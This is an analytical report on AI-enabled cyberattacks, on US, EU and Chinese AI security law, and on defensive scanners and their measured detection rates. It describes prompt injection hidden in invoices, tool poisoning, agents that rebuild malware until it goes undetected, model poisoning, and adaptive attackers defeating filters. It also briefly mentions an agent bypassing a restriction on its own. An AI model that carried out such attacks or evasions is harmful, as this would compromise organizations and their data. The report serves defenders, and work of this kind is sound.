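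Iranian groups used AI to process maritime data during a regional conflict and for phishing, which means tricking people into opening a malicious link or giving up a password. Google reported in January 2025 that the Iranian group APT42 had used Google's Gemini model to prepare phishing campaigns. Both uses support existing kinds of attack. Better wording makes phishing messages more convincing, and sorting shipping records by machine saves analysts time.

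### Old methods made faster, and what was new

Most criminal use of AI has sped up familiar work. Cisco's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026), guidance from June, notes that Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attacks with AI in early 2024. Hackers were using models for research, translation, coding help and deceptive messages. The later examples in the guidance are similar, including malware probably written with a model's help and a possible deepfake video of a chief executive.

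Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous accounts stood out for orchestration, which means having AI coordinate many steps of an attack instead of asking it for help with one. It also concluded that technical skill no longer separated these accounts from the rest.

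| Case | Established method | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian phishing | Deceptive emails | Speed and quality of writing |
| North Korean job applicants | Working under a false identity | People without the skills could get and keep the job |
| LAMEHUG | Malware that collects documents | A model composed the commands during the attack |
| GTG-1002 | A team of hackers with standard tools | A model carried out most steps, against many targets at once |
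| Russian espionage group, 2026 | Rewriting malware after defenders detect it | Agents detected the problem and rebuilt the malware themselves |

The last two come closest to something new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Russian group's agents tested its malware against security products and kept changing it until none detected it. Defenders have long relied on attackers needing days of work to recover from each detection. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly connected with Ukraine, European governments and military drones.

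The same account describes criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, this attacker also gathered more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

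Anthropic concludes that the way of working it documented in November 2025 has spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. CyberScoop went further and described the finding as the end of the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. These cases don't support so broad a conclusion, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they "aren't typical misuse". They show that some individuals can now run operations that once took a team, but the average criminal may still be using a chatbot to polish phishing emails.

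### The warnings of late 2026

Governments had expected AI to increase attacks. In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more efficient and cyber threats more frequent and intense. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of a transformation within months. But on September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, since the June warning, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes.

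The official assessment had changed by November 24, two months later, when the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The NCSC also said that attackers' costs had fallen, largely because attack software was widely available and attackers could combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

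The NCSC said that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said that basic security measures would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

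Much of the concern was about one program, ARTEX. A developer released it on GitHub in the summer of 2026 as a tool for authorized security testing. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents pursues it using whichever language model the user connects. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated November 13, reports that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Martin adds that ARTEX was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) links to a Wall Street Journal article that connected the tool to hacks in Japan.

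The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to inexpensive DeepSeek models, which showed no guardrails when users described the work as security testing. In 2025, GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude, and it lost its accounts when Anthropic noticed. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider is watching for misuse. One developer's safeguards can therefore push attackers toward other models without stopping them.

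On December 5, the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that the campaigns began by October and that their targets include government and law enforcement. An executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the term in the FBI's title is not a claim about what the tools can do.

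According to the FBI, the agents quickly combine several small configuration mistakes to take control of a system. The bureau also warned that attackers can hide instructions in emails and supplier invoices to trick an organization's own AI tools, but it did not describe a real case of this. The imaginary company's invoice agent faces the same danger.

The FBI named no victims and didn't say how many incidents there were. Skinner reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure organizations. So the evidence for a rise comes from agencies that see many incidents, but the public can't calculate how large the rise is.

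On December 1, the NCSC issued another warning, this time about a test rather than attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Criminals may not have had access to such models. In the attacks Anthropic described in September, the hackers used its weaker models, so the incidents of 2026 may understate what attackers could do with the best ones.

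### Whether criminals can rent a complete break-in

Cisco forecast that state hackers' methods would reach ordinary criminals and lead to agents on the dark web "that can be rented to perform end-to-end hacks". In the passage TechCentral.ie reprinted, Cisco added that this would "democratise advanced cyber capabilities" and flood defenders with attacks at machine speed.

The most important part of Cisco's prediction came true within nine months. ARTEX can carry out an attack from surveying the target to stealing its data, and the FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use it for complex operations. It was easier to get than Cisco expected, because anyone could download it from a public website. After the developer withdrew it on October 8, copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, remained available.

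Counts of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet suggest that the withdrawal had little effect. The FBI cites more than 1,600 in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which credits The Hacker News, reports 8,427 between June 1 and November 24, 90% of them first seen after October 8. The larger count probably includes panels that had since disappeared, so the difference between the two doesn't measure growth. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

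The rental market is harder to confirm. Cisco described a service in which a customer pays for an agent that carries out the whole attack, but the official warnings don't document one. Attackers can buy illegally resold access to models, according to the NCSC, and they can get a commercial version of ARTEX, but neither is quite what Cisco described. Free software may have made such a service less necessary, though a customer who can't set up ARTEX might still pay someone who can.

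Cisco was also partly wrong about how these capabilities reach criminals. ARTEX came to them from a public tool that its developer says he meant for defenders, not from a government's hackers. The phrase "advanced capabilities" is questionable too, because the NCSC found that the tools do nothing a typical attacker couldn't do before. Criminals have mostly gained speed and persistence, and people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks.

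### What incident reports leave out

An attack becomes part of the public record only if somebody notices it, recognizes the role of AI and decides to disclose it. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks. If victims notice half of them, recognize AI in a fifth of those and disclose three in ten of the remainder, the public learns of

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 30 attacks.

If investigators become twice as good at recognizing AI, the number rises to 60 even if the number of attacks stays the same. This may explain some of the increase in late 2026, because defenders learned what ARTEX looks like from the FBI's November notice. The notice probably can't explain the whole increase, since the NCSC dates the rise to September, before the notice appeared.

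The FBI's fraud statistics illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether a scam used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that AI played a confirmed part in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%. The FBI thinks the true amount could be higher. These figures don't support iTnews' conclusion that most victims failed to recognize AI, because many of the other scams may not have used any.

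Companies also decide what to disclose, and each sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic can observe how attackers use Claude but not how they use other models, though it assumes the patterns are similar. Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment discourages victims from disclosing attacks. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that the US Congress had let a program that protected companies from liability lapse, which made the sharing of threat information with the government uncertain.

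Official accounts of the same incident can also differ. The FBI's November notice says that an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 organizations' accounts. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days after the notice's date, carries a version that says the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins". The first wording could mean more than 2,250 further break-ins, while the second may mean none.

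Attacks are also becoming harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic says this no longer works because AI gives individuals similar abilities. SecurityInfoWatch reports Cisco's finding that states and criminals often use the same infrastructure and AI tactics, and both have used ARTEX. Finding ARTEX in a network therefore reveals very little about who put it there.

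The attacks on record are also the ones that were easiest to catch. The NCSC calls today's attack agents noisy because they send many requests in a short time, and it expects that future agents could be built for stealth. An agent that makes one request an hour, or a spy who uses a model only to plan, would leave few of the signs that the FBI tells defenders to look for.

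## The report's comparison of law in the United States, the European Union and China

Cisco saw "a definitive shift" in government AI policy in 2025, away from safety agreements and rules that protect fundamental rights and toward innovation and investment. It said the United States was relying on existing laws, while the European Union was simplifying its rules and stimulating investment, partly with public money. China, it said, was spreading AI through state planning while controlling the social risks of "anthropomorphic and emotional AI".

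State of AI Security 2026 is mostly accurate about the general direction of policy in 2025, but the rules relevant to Cisco's three warnings followed that direction less consistently. For example, the EU's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, during the shift the report describes.

### The United States: existing law and voluntary cooperation

President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the security of AI systems. Cisco is therefore right that the federal government relies mainly on existing laws.

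The federal document closest to Cisco's warnings is newer than its report. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- Within 30 days, the cybersecurity agency CISA had to issue binding directives on defending civilian government systems. It also had to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals.
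- Within 30 days, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.
- Within 60 days, several agencies had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

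Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives August 1 as the deadline for the framework. Developers can decline to take part. The order does not authorize a mandatory license for new models or place any duty on companies that build or use agents. The clearinghouse could help with ordinary programming mistakes, such as the file-access flaw in the WhatsApp server, but not with prompt injection.

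The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal purpose. The wording fits hackers who use tools like ARTEX and may also fit someone who hijacks another company's agent with a hidden instruction. It fits poorly when an agent gets around a restriction by itself, because computer intrusion law mainly punishes deliberate acts. Prosecution also has little effect on hackers who work for foreign governments.

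Cisco's announcement of the second edition oversimplifies US law by leaving out the states. According to JikGuard's *Cisco Introduces the State of AI Security Report for 2025*, the first edition had described a fragmented, state-by-state approach, with more than 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone. Some state laws go further than federal law. Since January 2026, for instance, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

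The federal government has tried to limit such laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links the June order to one from December 2025 on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. An executive order can direct agencies to oppose state laws, but it cannot repeal them, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Most federal guidance on testing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose frameworks are voluntary. As Conley and Chang note, NIST's framework for managing AI risks and its supplement on generative AI call for adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on securing AI agents and listed indirect prompt injection among the risks.

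### The European Union: strict duties, postponed

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated November 19, a few weeks before Cisco's team wrote its report. The proposal became law as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026.

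| Duty | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Document a model for authorities and for companies that build on it (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for open-weight models | August 2, 2025, for new models |
| Test the model with attacks, protect it and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025, for new models |
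| Make the system accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| Agree in writing on what information and help suppliers will give (Article 25) | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | The same dates as Article 15 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates as Article 15 |

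Article 15 comes closest to addressing Cisco's warnings about prompt injection and poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its general requirement is broad enough to include it.

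Most office agents, however, are not high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on that list, so Article 15 would probably not apply to the imaginary company's invoice agent. It would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, even though an attacker could hide the same kind of instruction in an invoice as in a résumé.

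The amendment postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months from August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this as the most significant change for most businesses. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved back 12 months to August 2028. The official reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the text of Article 15, so for security, "postponing" is a more accurate description than Cisco's "simplifying".

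The delay can extend past these dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same type. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A company that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting Article 15, although few AI products go that long without a major change.

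Even after the duties start, companies will need to know what counts as enough testing. Conley and Chang point out that neither Article 15 nor NIST's frameworks specify whether testers should use single messages or whole conversations. In their own tests, GPT-5.4 did far worse in whole conversations, so the choice could decide whether a system appears to comply. Cisco sells multi-turn testing and would benefit if regulators required it, but the rules do leave the question open. The European standards still in preparation could settle it.

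### Supply-chain documents and incident reports in the EU

The amendment made some supply-chain rules stricter. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk system, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such a change in advance. Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the amendment, breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

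Free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the written agreements, unless they are general-purpose models. The exemption is sensible because a volunteer who publishes a small library can't negotiate with every company that uses it. But it means the agreements don't cover the part of the supply chain where attackers have had the most confirmed success, which includes open-source libraries such as LiteLLM.

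Article 53 also exempts developers of open-weight models under a free license from its documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning roughly that it is among the most capable. They must still publish a summary of their training data. The summary describes broad sources, so it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. Article 53 doesn't require the signed record of a model's origin that Cisco wants.

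A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to keep a list of the main components in each product. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, this list would help a manufacturer quickly identify its affected products. The law set September 2026 as the start date for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and December 2027 for most other duties. A high-risk AI system that meets the law's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union repeated this existing rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

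The AI Act's incident reporting requirement is narrow. Article 73 took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A "serious incident" must also involve harm such as a death, major damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. If a hijacked agent leaked a price list, its provider might not have to report it under this article.

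The amendment contains very little about agents. It lists "agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. Organizations that certify AI systems can use this code to state that they are competent to assess agents, but it adds no security requirement for agents.

A change in supervision will probably affect agents more. The EU's AI Office now generally supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. It can order access to these systems, inspect offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue on companies that refuse to cooperate. National authorities still supervise most agents that run on another company's model.

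### China: adoption targets, standards and a promised law

Cisco accurately describes China's approach as state-led. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of new devices and agents by 2027. The other half of Cisco's description matches draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in when users showed signs of dependence or distress.

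Those rules, which Cisco's summary highlights, protect people from unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. They do little about the threats Cisco warns of, such as malicious connectors, hidden instructions and agents with too much access. A more relevant rule, in force since November 2025, requires operators of computer networks in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. The rule is not specific to AI, but it would cover a large data theft through an agent.

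China has also produced nearly 200 key technical standards for AI, an industry ministry official said in August 2026 (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). In November the market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 cover general subjects, including security and trustworthiness. China and several other countries also drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including the "poisoning" of models. The totals come from the Chinese government and its news agency, and they measure activity more than protection, because companies can often choose whether to follow a standard.

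On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the agency also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as well as laws on data, computing power and algorithms. These standards could cover every stage that Cisco worries about, from training data to deployed agents. But China still has no national law devoted to AI, and Caixin's account includes no draft or deadline.

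Officials had made similar promises before, too. The justice minister had said in March that China would accelerate research on AI legislation, and the planning agency had promised on July 31 to speed up the law itself, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The agency's spokesman said AI should develop both quickly and steadily. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. The security ministry's support makes a law more likely but doesn't indicate how much of the law would concern cybersecurity.

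### Whether the turn continued

The turn toward innovation continued in 2026, but without a general retreat from security rules. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites a report that describes China as moving from technological development alone toward practical use with comprehensive regulation. This description exaggerates the change, because China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, but the shift it describes is in the opposite direction to the one Cisco saw worldwide.

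The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the EU amendment for a broad pause. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, but it also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. For the security of agents and their suppliers, the delay matters more than the ban because most of the relevant duties are still a year or more away.

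The American change is harder to classify as favoring either innovation or safety. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* emphasizes the government's growing concern about what malicious users can do with advanced models. The June order responds mainly by helping defenders, which fits a pro-industry approach. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, welcomed the order, praising the faster security patches and the early access to advanced models for "trusted defenders", a group that could well include Cisco.

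## Cisco's advice and tools, and how well such defenses have tested

Cisco's main advice is to secure the connections between agents and tools. According to TechCentral.ie, it wants companies to treat MCP servers, registries of agent tools and context brokers (software that passes information to a model) "with the same hardened approach as they would an API gateway or database". An API gateway is a checkpoint for requests from other programs. Cisco also recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and monitoring what they do. Most of this is ordinary security practice. Limiting an agent's access has more support than using software to recognize attacks. Cisco's own skill scanner caught between 2.5% and 91% of malicious skills, depending on the test.

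### Applying the advice to the office agent

Companies normally require a login for a database, restrict who can connect and record each request. The imaginary company with the invoice agent could do the same for its two MCP servers and install only connectors that somebody has checked. Chang's slides also recommend keeping a connector at one version and requiring signatures. If the company had installed one of the Postmark package's first 15 versions and kept it, it would not have received the malicious update. This would not stop an instruction hidden in an invoice, because it arrives through a legitimate connector.

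**Least privilege** means giving a person or program only the access that a task requires. The agent needs to look up orders and write to suppliers, but it doesn't need payroll records or the ability to email strangers. With these limits, an instruction to forward correspondence to an outside address fails even if the model follows it. But the agent could still send one supplier's prices to another, or treat a false notice about a new bank account as real.

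Help Net Security adds continuous authentication, or checking identity and permissions throughout a session instead of only at login. This would stop an attacker who poses as the invoice agent to send requests to the payments agent, but it wouldn't stop the real invoice agent from passing on an attacker's instruction under its own name. Login keys that expire quickly offer similar protection against the use of stolen keys. Some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM still worked almost five months later.

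Monitoring could raise an alarm when the agent reads hundreds of unrelated orders or writes to a new address, but it usually detects a theft only after the theft has started. What it detects also depends heavily on what the company monitors. The Postmark connector added its hidden recipient after the agent had made a normal request, so a record of the agent's actions would have shown nothing unusual, while a log of outgoing mail would have shown the extra address.

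Chang's advice to match controls to an organization's experience with AI helps a company decide what to do first, though it doesn't block any attack by itself. While employees only used the chat window, the company had no agent actions to trace. Once the agent could write to suppliers, the company needed a record of what the agent did. It should also require human approval before letting the agent make payments.

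Chang and colleagues gave stricter advice alongside their tests of open-weight models. They told organizations not to use a model's output to automate other services where this could affect security. Taken literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent.

### The pickle fuzzer and the three scanners

Cisco lists four open-source projects in the announcement of its report. One of them, the pickle fuzzer, tests programs that scan model files by giving them large numbers of strange inputs to see whether they fail. A company wouldn't use it to check a model it had downloaded. Scanners usually reject randomly altered pickle files immediately, so Cisco's fuzzer builds each file one instruction at a time. It keeps track of what the previous instructions have stored, lists the instructions that would be valid next, picks one at random and sometimes alters its values. A scanner can process the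 resulting files, which are odd enough to expose its mistakes.

Cisco first used the fuzzer on its own commercial scanner. Some unusual files made the scanner crash or stop early, so an attacker could have used them to hide malicious code. One flaw involved references to stored items that didn't exist. Cisco fixed its scanner and found similar flaws in three widely used open-source scanners, ModelScan, Fickling and Picklescan. When Cisco uploaded two test files to Hugging Face, some of the site's scanners never finished, although the antivirus program ClamAV marked the files as suspicious. Cisco announced fixes for Fickling and Picklescan but not for ModelScan.

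The other three projects examine things a company might connect to an agent. Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, *A2A Security Scanner* and *Skill Scanner* describe how the projects work.

| Scanner | What it takes in | What it checks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Running servers, configuration files, saved tool lists or source code | Known attack patterns, the meaning of descriptions, and whether the code does what they claim | A verdict for each tool, with the severity of any problem |
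| A2A | Agent cards, source code or running agents | Known attack patterns, compliance with the A2A standard, and the behavior of running agents | Threats such as impersonation or instructions hidden in a card |
| Skill | A skill's instructions, scripts and compiled code | Known attack patterns, chains of commands, and how data moves through the code | Findings by severity, which can also block a software release |

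All three use YARA, a system for writing rules that match suspicious text or code. They can also ask a language model to judge what a description or script is meant to do. For the code-search tool in Chang's example, the MCP scanner's report quotes the hidden instruction and classifies it as highly severe tool poisoning. The slides recommend isolating or blocking such a server.

Cisco warns in the skill scanner's documentation that "No findings ≠ no risk", that the scanner can miss attacks and raise false alarms, and that a person still has to review the results.

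The classifications in these reports come from Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, released in December 2025. It organizes threats into 19 attacker objectives and more than 150 techniques and subtechniques, and links them to lists by NIST, MITRE and OWASP. This lets a team that scans connectors and a team that investigates incidents use the same name for the same attack. Chang's slides compare the framework with others on seven points and give it full marks on all of them. Cisco chose the points, so the comparison is weak evidence that its framework is better.

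### The Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, which estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their configuration files, which describe each model's structure. If that is inconclusive, it compares their parameters in five ways. One comparison looks at how each model arranges tokens relative to one another, a pattern that differs between training runs and survives fine-tuning. The kit combines the five results into a score from 0 to 1. It can also compare a single model with a database of about 150 known base models.

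Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, using a score of 0.70 as the dividing line. Help Net Security reports an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. These percentages reveal the individual errors:

- The kit recognized 52 of the 55 related pairs and missed three, which gives the recall.
- It wrongly matched one unrelated pair, so 52 of its 53 matches were correct, which gives the precision.
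- It was right about 107 of the 111 pairs, which gives the accuracy.

Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. Such changes would explain why the kit missed a related pair, but it's less clear how they would cause a false match.

The kit was correct on 96.4% of the pairs in this set, but with only 111 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. Its accuracy on new pairs is probably lower than 96.4%, because the developers seem to have tested the kit on examples they had used to adjust it. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* explains that they used a benchmark to set the weight of each of the five comparisons, and that benchmark also had 111 pairs.

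Half of the pairs in the test were related, but a downloaded model will be unrelated to nearly all 150 entries in the database. At the test's rate of one false match in 56 unrelated pairs, each search of the whole database would produce two or three false matches. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single error and leaves out the kit's first step, which excludes base models of a very different size.

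The kit can also report a confirmed match from the configuration files alone, although Cisco acknowledges that these files can't show whether someone copied a model's parameters or trained them independently. The kit could therefore mistake an independently trained model for a copy. Such errors may be rare, since the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, in the test.

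In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the kit to Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built from Alibaba's Qwen. For each of 22 Nemotron models with documented Qwen origins, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184. On average, 20.9% of these were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the catalog. For six Nemotron models built from Meta's Llama, the share was zero. A method from the company VAIL that compares how models behave ranked the groups in the same order, but VAIL's staff helped write the study, so this was not an outside check. The researchers caution that similarity does not prove descent, because models can resemble each other for other reasons, such as shared training data.

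Outside work supports Cisco's view that the records are poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face don't document a parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir also built a model-tracing tool that needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It can also compare a merged model with a database of possible parents to estimate which ones went into it, which is otherwise very hard to do.

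The invoice company could use such tools to confirm that its model was derived from the one named on the download page, but not to rule out a backdoor.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A limit on permissions works even if nobody recognizes the attack. If the invoice agent can't email strangers, a hidden instruction can't make it do so, no matter how it is worded or how many times it is tried. But the company must find every way the agent can send data out and make sure the software enforces the limit. Enforcement can fail, as it did when a programming error made GitHub's lockdown mode check the wrong person's permissions.

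The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM tested one such limit. At least half of the installations did not automatically take the newest version. Setting the version in advance protected users without anyone having to identify the malware, but it also delays security fixes.

The NCSC thinks basic security measures would prevent nearly all the AI-driven attacks it had seen, which gives broader support for ordinary precautions. But this is an expert judgment about hackers who use agents, and it doesn't measure how well the same precautions protect a company's own agent from hidden instructions.

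Limiting an agent's access can't prevent misuse of the access it needs for its work. The banking agent in Gong and colleagues' tests needed permission to make payments, and the same permission covered the attacker's altered amount. A company can require human approval, but if the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and each check takes two minutes, somebody has to spend almost seven hours a day approving them, which may be most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Requiring approval only for new bank details and unusually large amounts would take far less time, and people would be less likely to approve everything without looking.

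Companies face a similar choice with file formats. Using safetensors instead of pickle removes the risk of running code from the file. The main drawback is having to convert existing models, and a company may have to give up an older one that nobody has converted.

### Filters that try to recognize attacks

In 2026, researchers tested how well Cisco's skill scanner distinguishes malicious material from harmless material, and got very different results. The tests appear in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026).

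| Test of Cisco's skill scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, June | 15.4% (10 of 65) | 0% (0 of 13) |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, August, local analysis only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, November, standard checks | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, November, with a language model | 85% (68 of 80) | 67% (40 of 60) |

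The tests used different skills and settings, so they don't show that the scanner improved between August and November. In the first two tests, it missed most attacks but rarely raised a false alarm. In the November test, it caught most attacks but also flagged more than half of the harmless skills, so a malicious skill was only about 1.7 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger a warning.

In the imaginary marketplace of 10,000 skills, 10 of them malicious, the scanner's standard checks would catch about nine malicious skills at the November rates, but would also flag about 5,500 harmless ones. At the August rates, they would flag about 110 harmless skills and probably catch no malicious ones. In either case, a company would still need to read skills before installing them.

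Adding a language model made the scanner worse on both measures in November. The researchers used a small model, with eight billion parameters. A larger one might do better, as might Cisco's optional step for removing false alarms. The researchers' own system caught as many malicious skills with only five false alarms. But it used a 122-billion-parameter model for its main decisions and observed what the skills did when they ran, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

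Researchers have found similar problems with the MCP scanner. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested detection tools on servers with a common programming mistake that lets outside input reach a dangerous operation. Its own tool missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers, while Cisco's scanner missed at least 63.8%. Cisco's scanner also raised false alarms because its language model relied on the descriptions of the servers' tools and flagged powerful but legitimate ones as unsafe. The test partly covered a weakness the scanner wasn't mainly built to find, although Cisco did present the scanner as a way to "identify vulnerabilities in MCP servers".

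*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran the MCP scanner offline, with only its pattern rules, on 1,907 agent sessions involving tampered servers. It concluded that the scanner could not replace a detector trained on such attacks. It had to exclude another 2,068 sessions because their attacks came through files, web pages, stored memory or other routes, which gave the scanner no MCP server to inspect. The scanner would miss an instruction hidden in an invoice for the same reason.

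For pickle files, *SafePickle* (2026) compared existing scanners on 727 files from Hugging Face. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and the malware-checking service VirusTotal scored between 7.23% and 62.75%. The researchers' own scanner, which learned to recognize malicious files from examples, scored 90.01%, but only 81.22% on files from a different collection. Filters often do worse on material unlike the examples used to build them. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits reports uploading a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, where none of the existing scanners detected it.

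Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 85% of malicious messages, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is about 80%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 published defenses.

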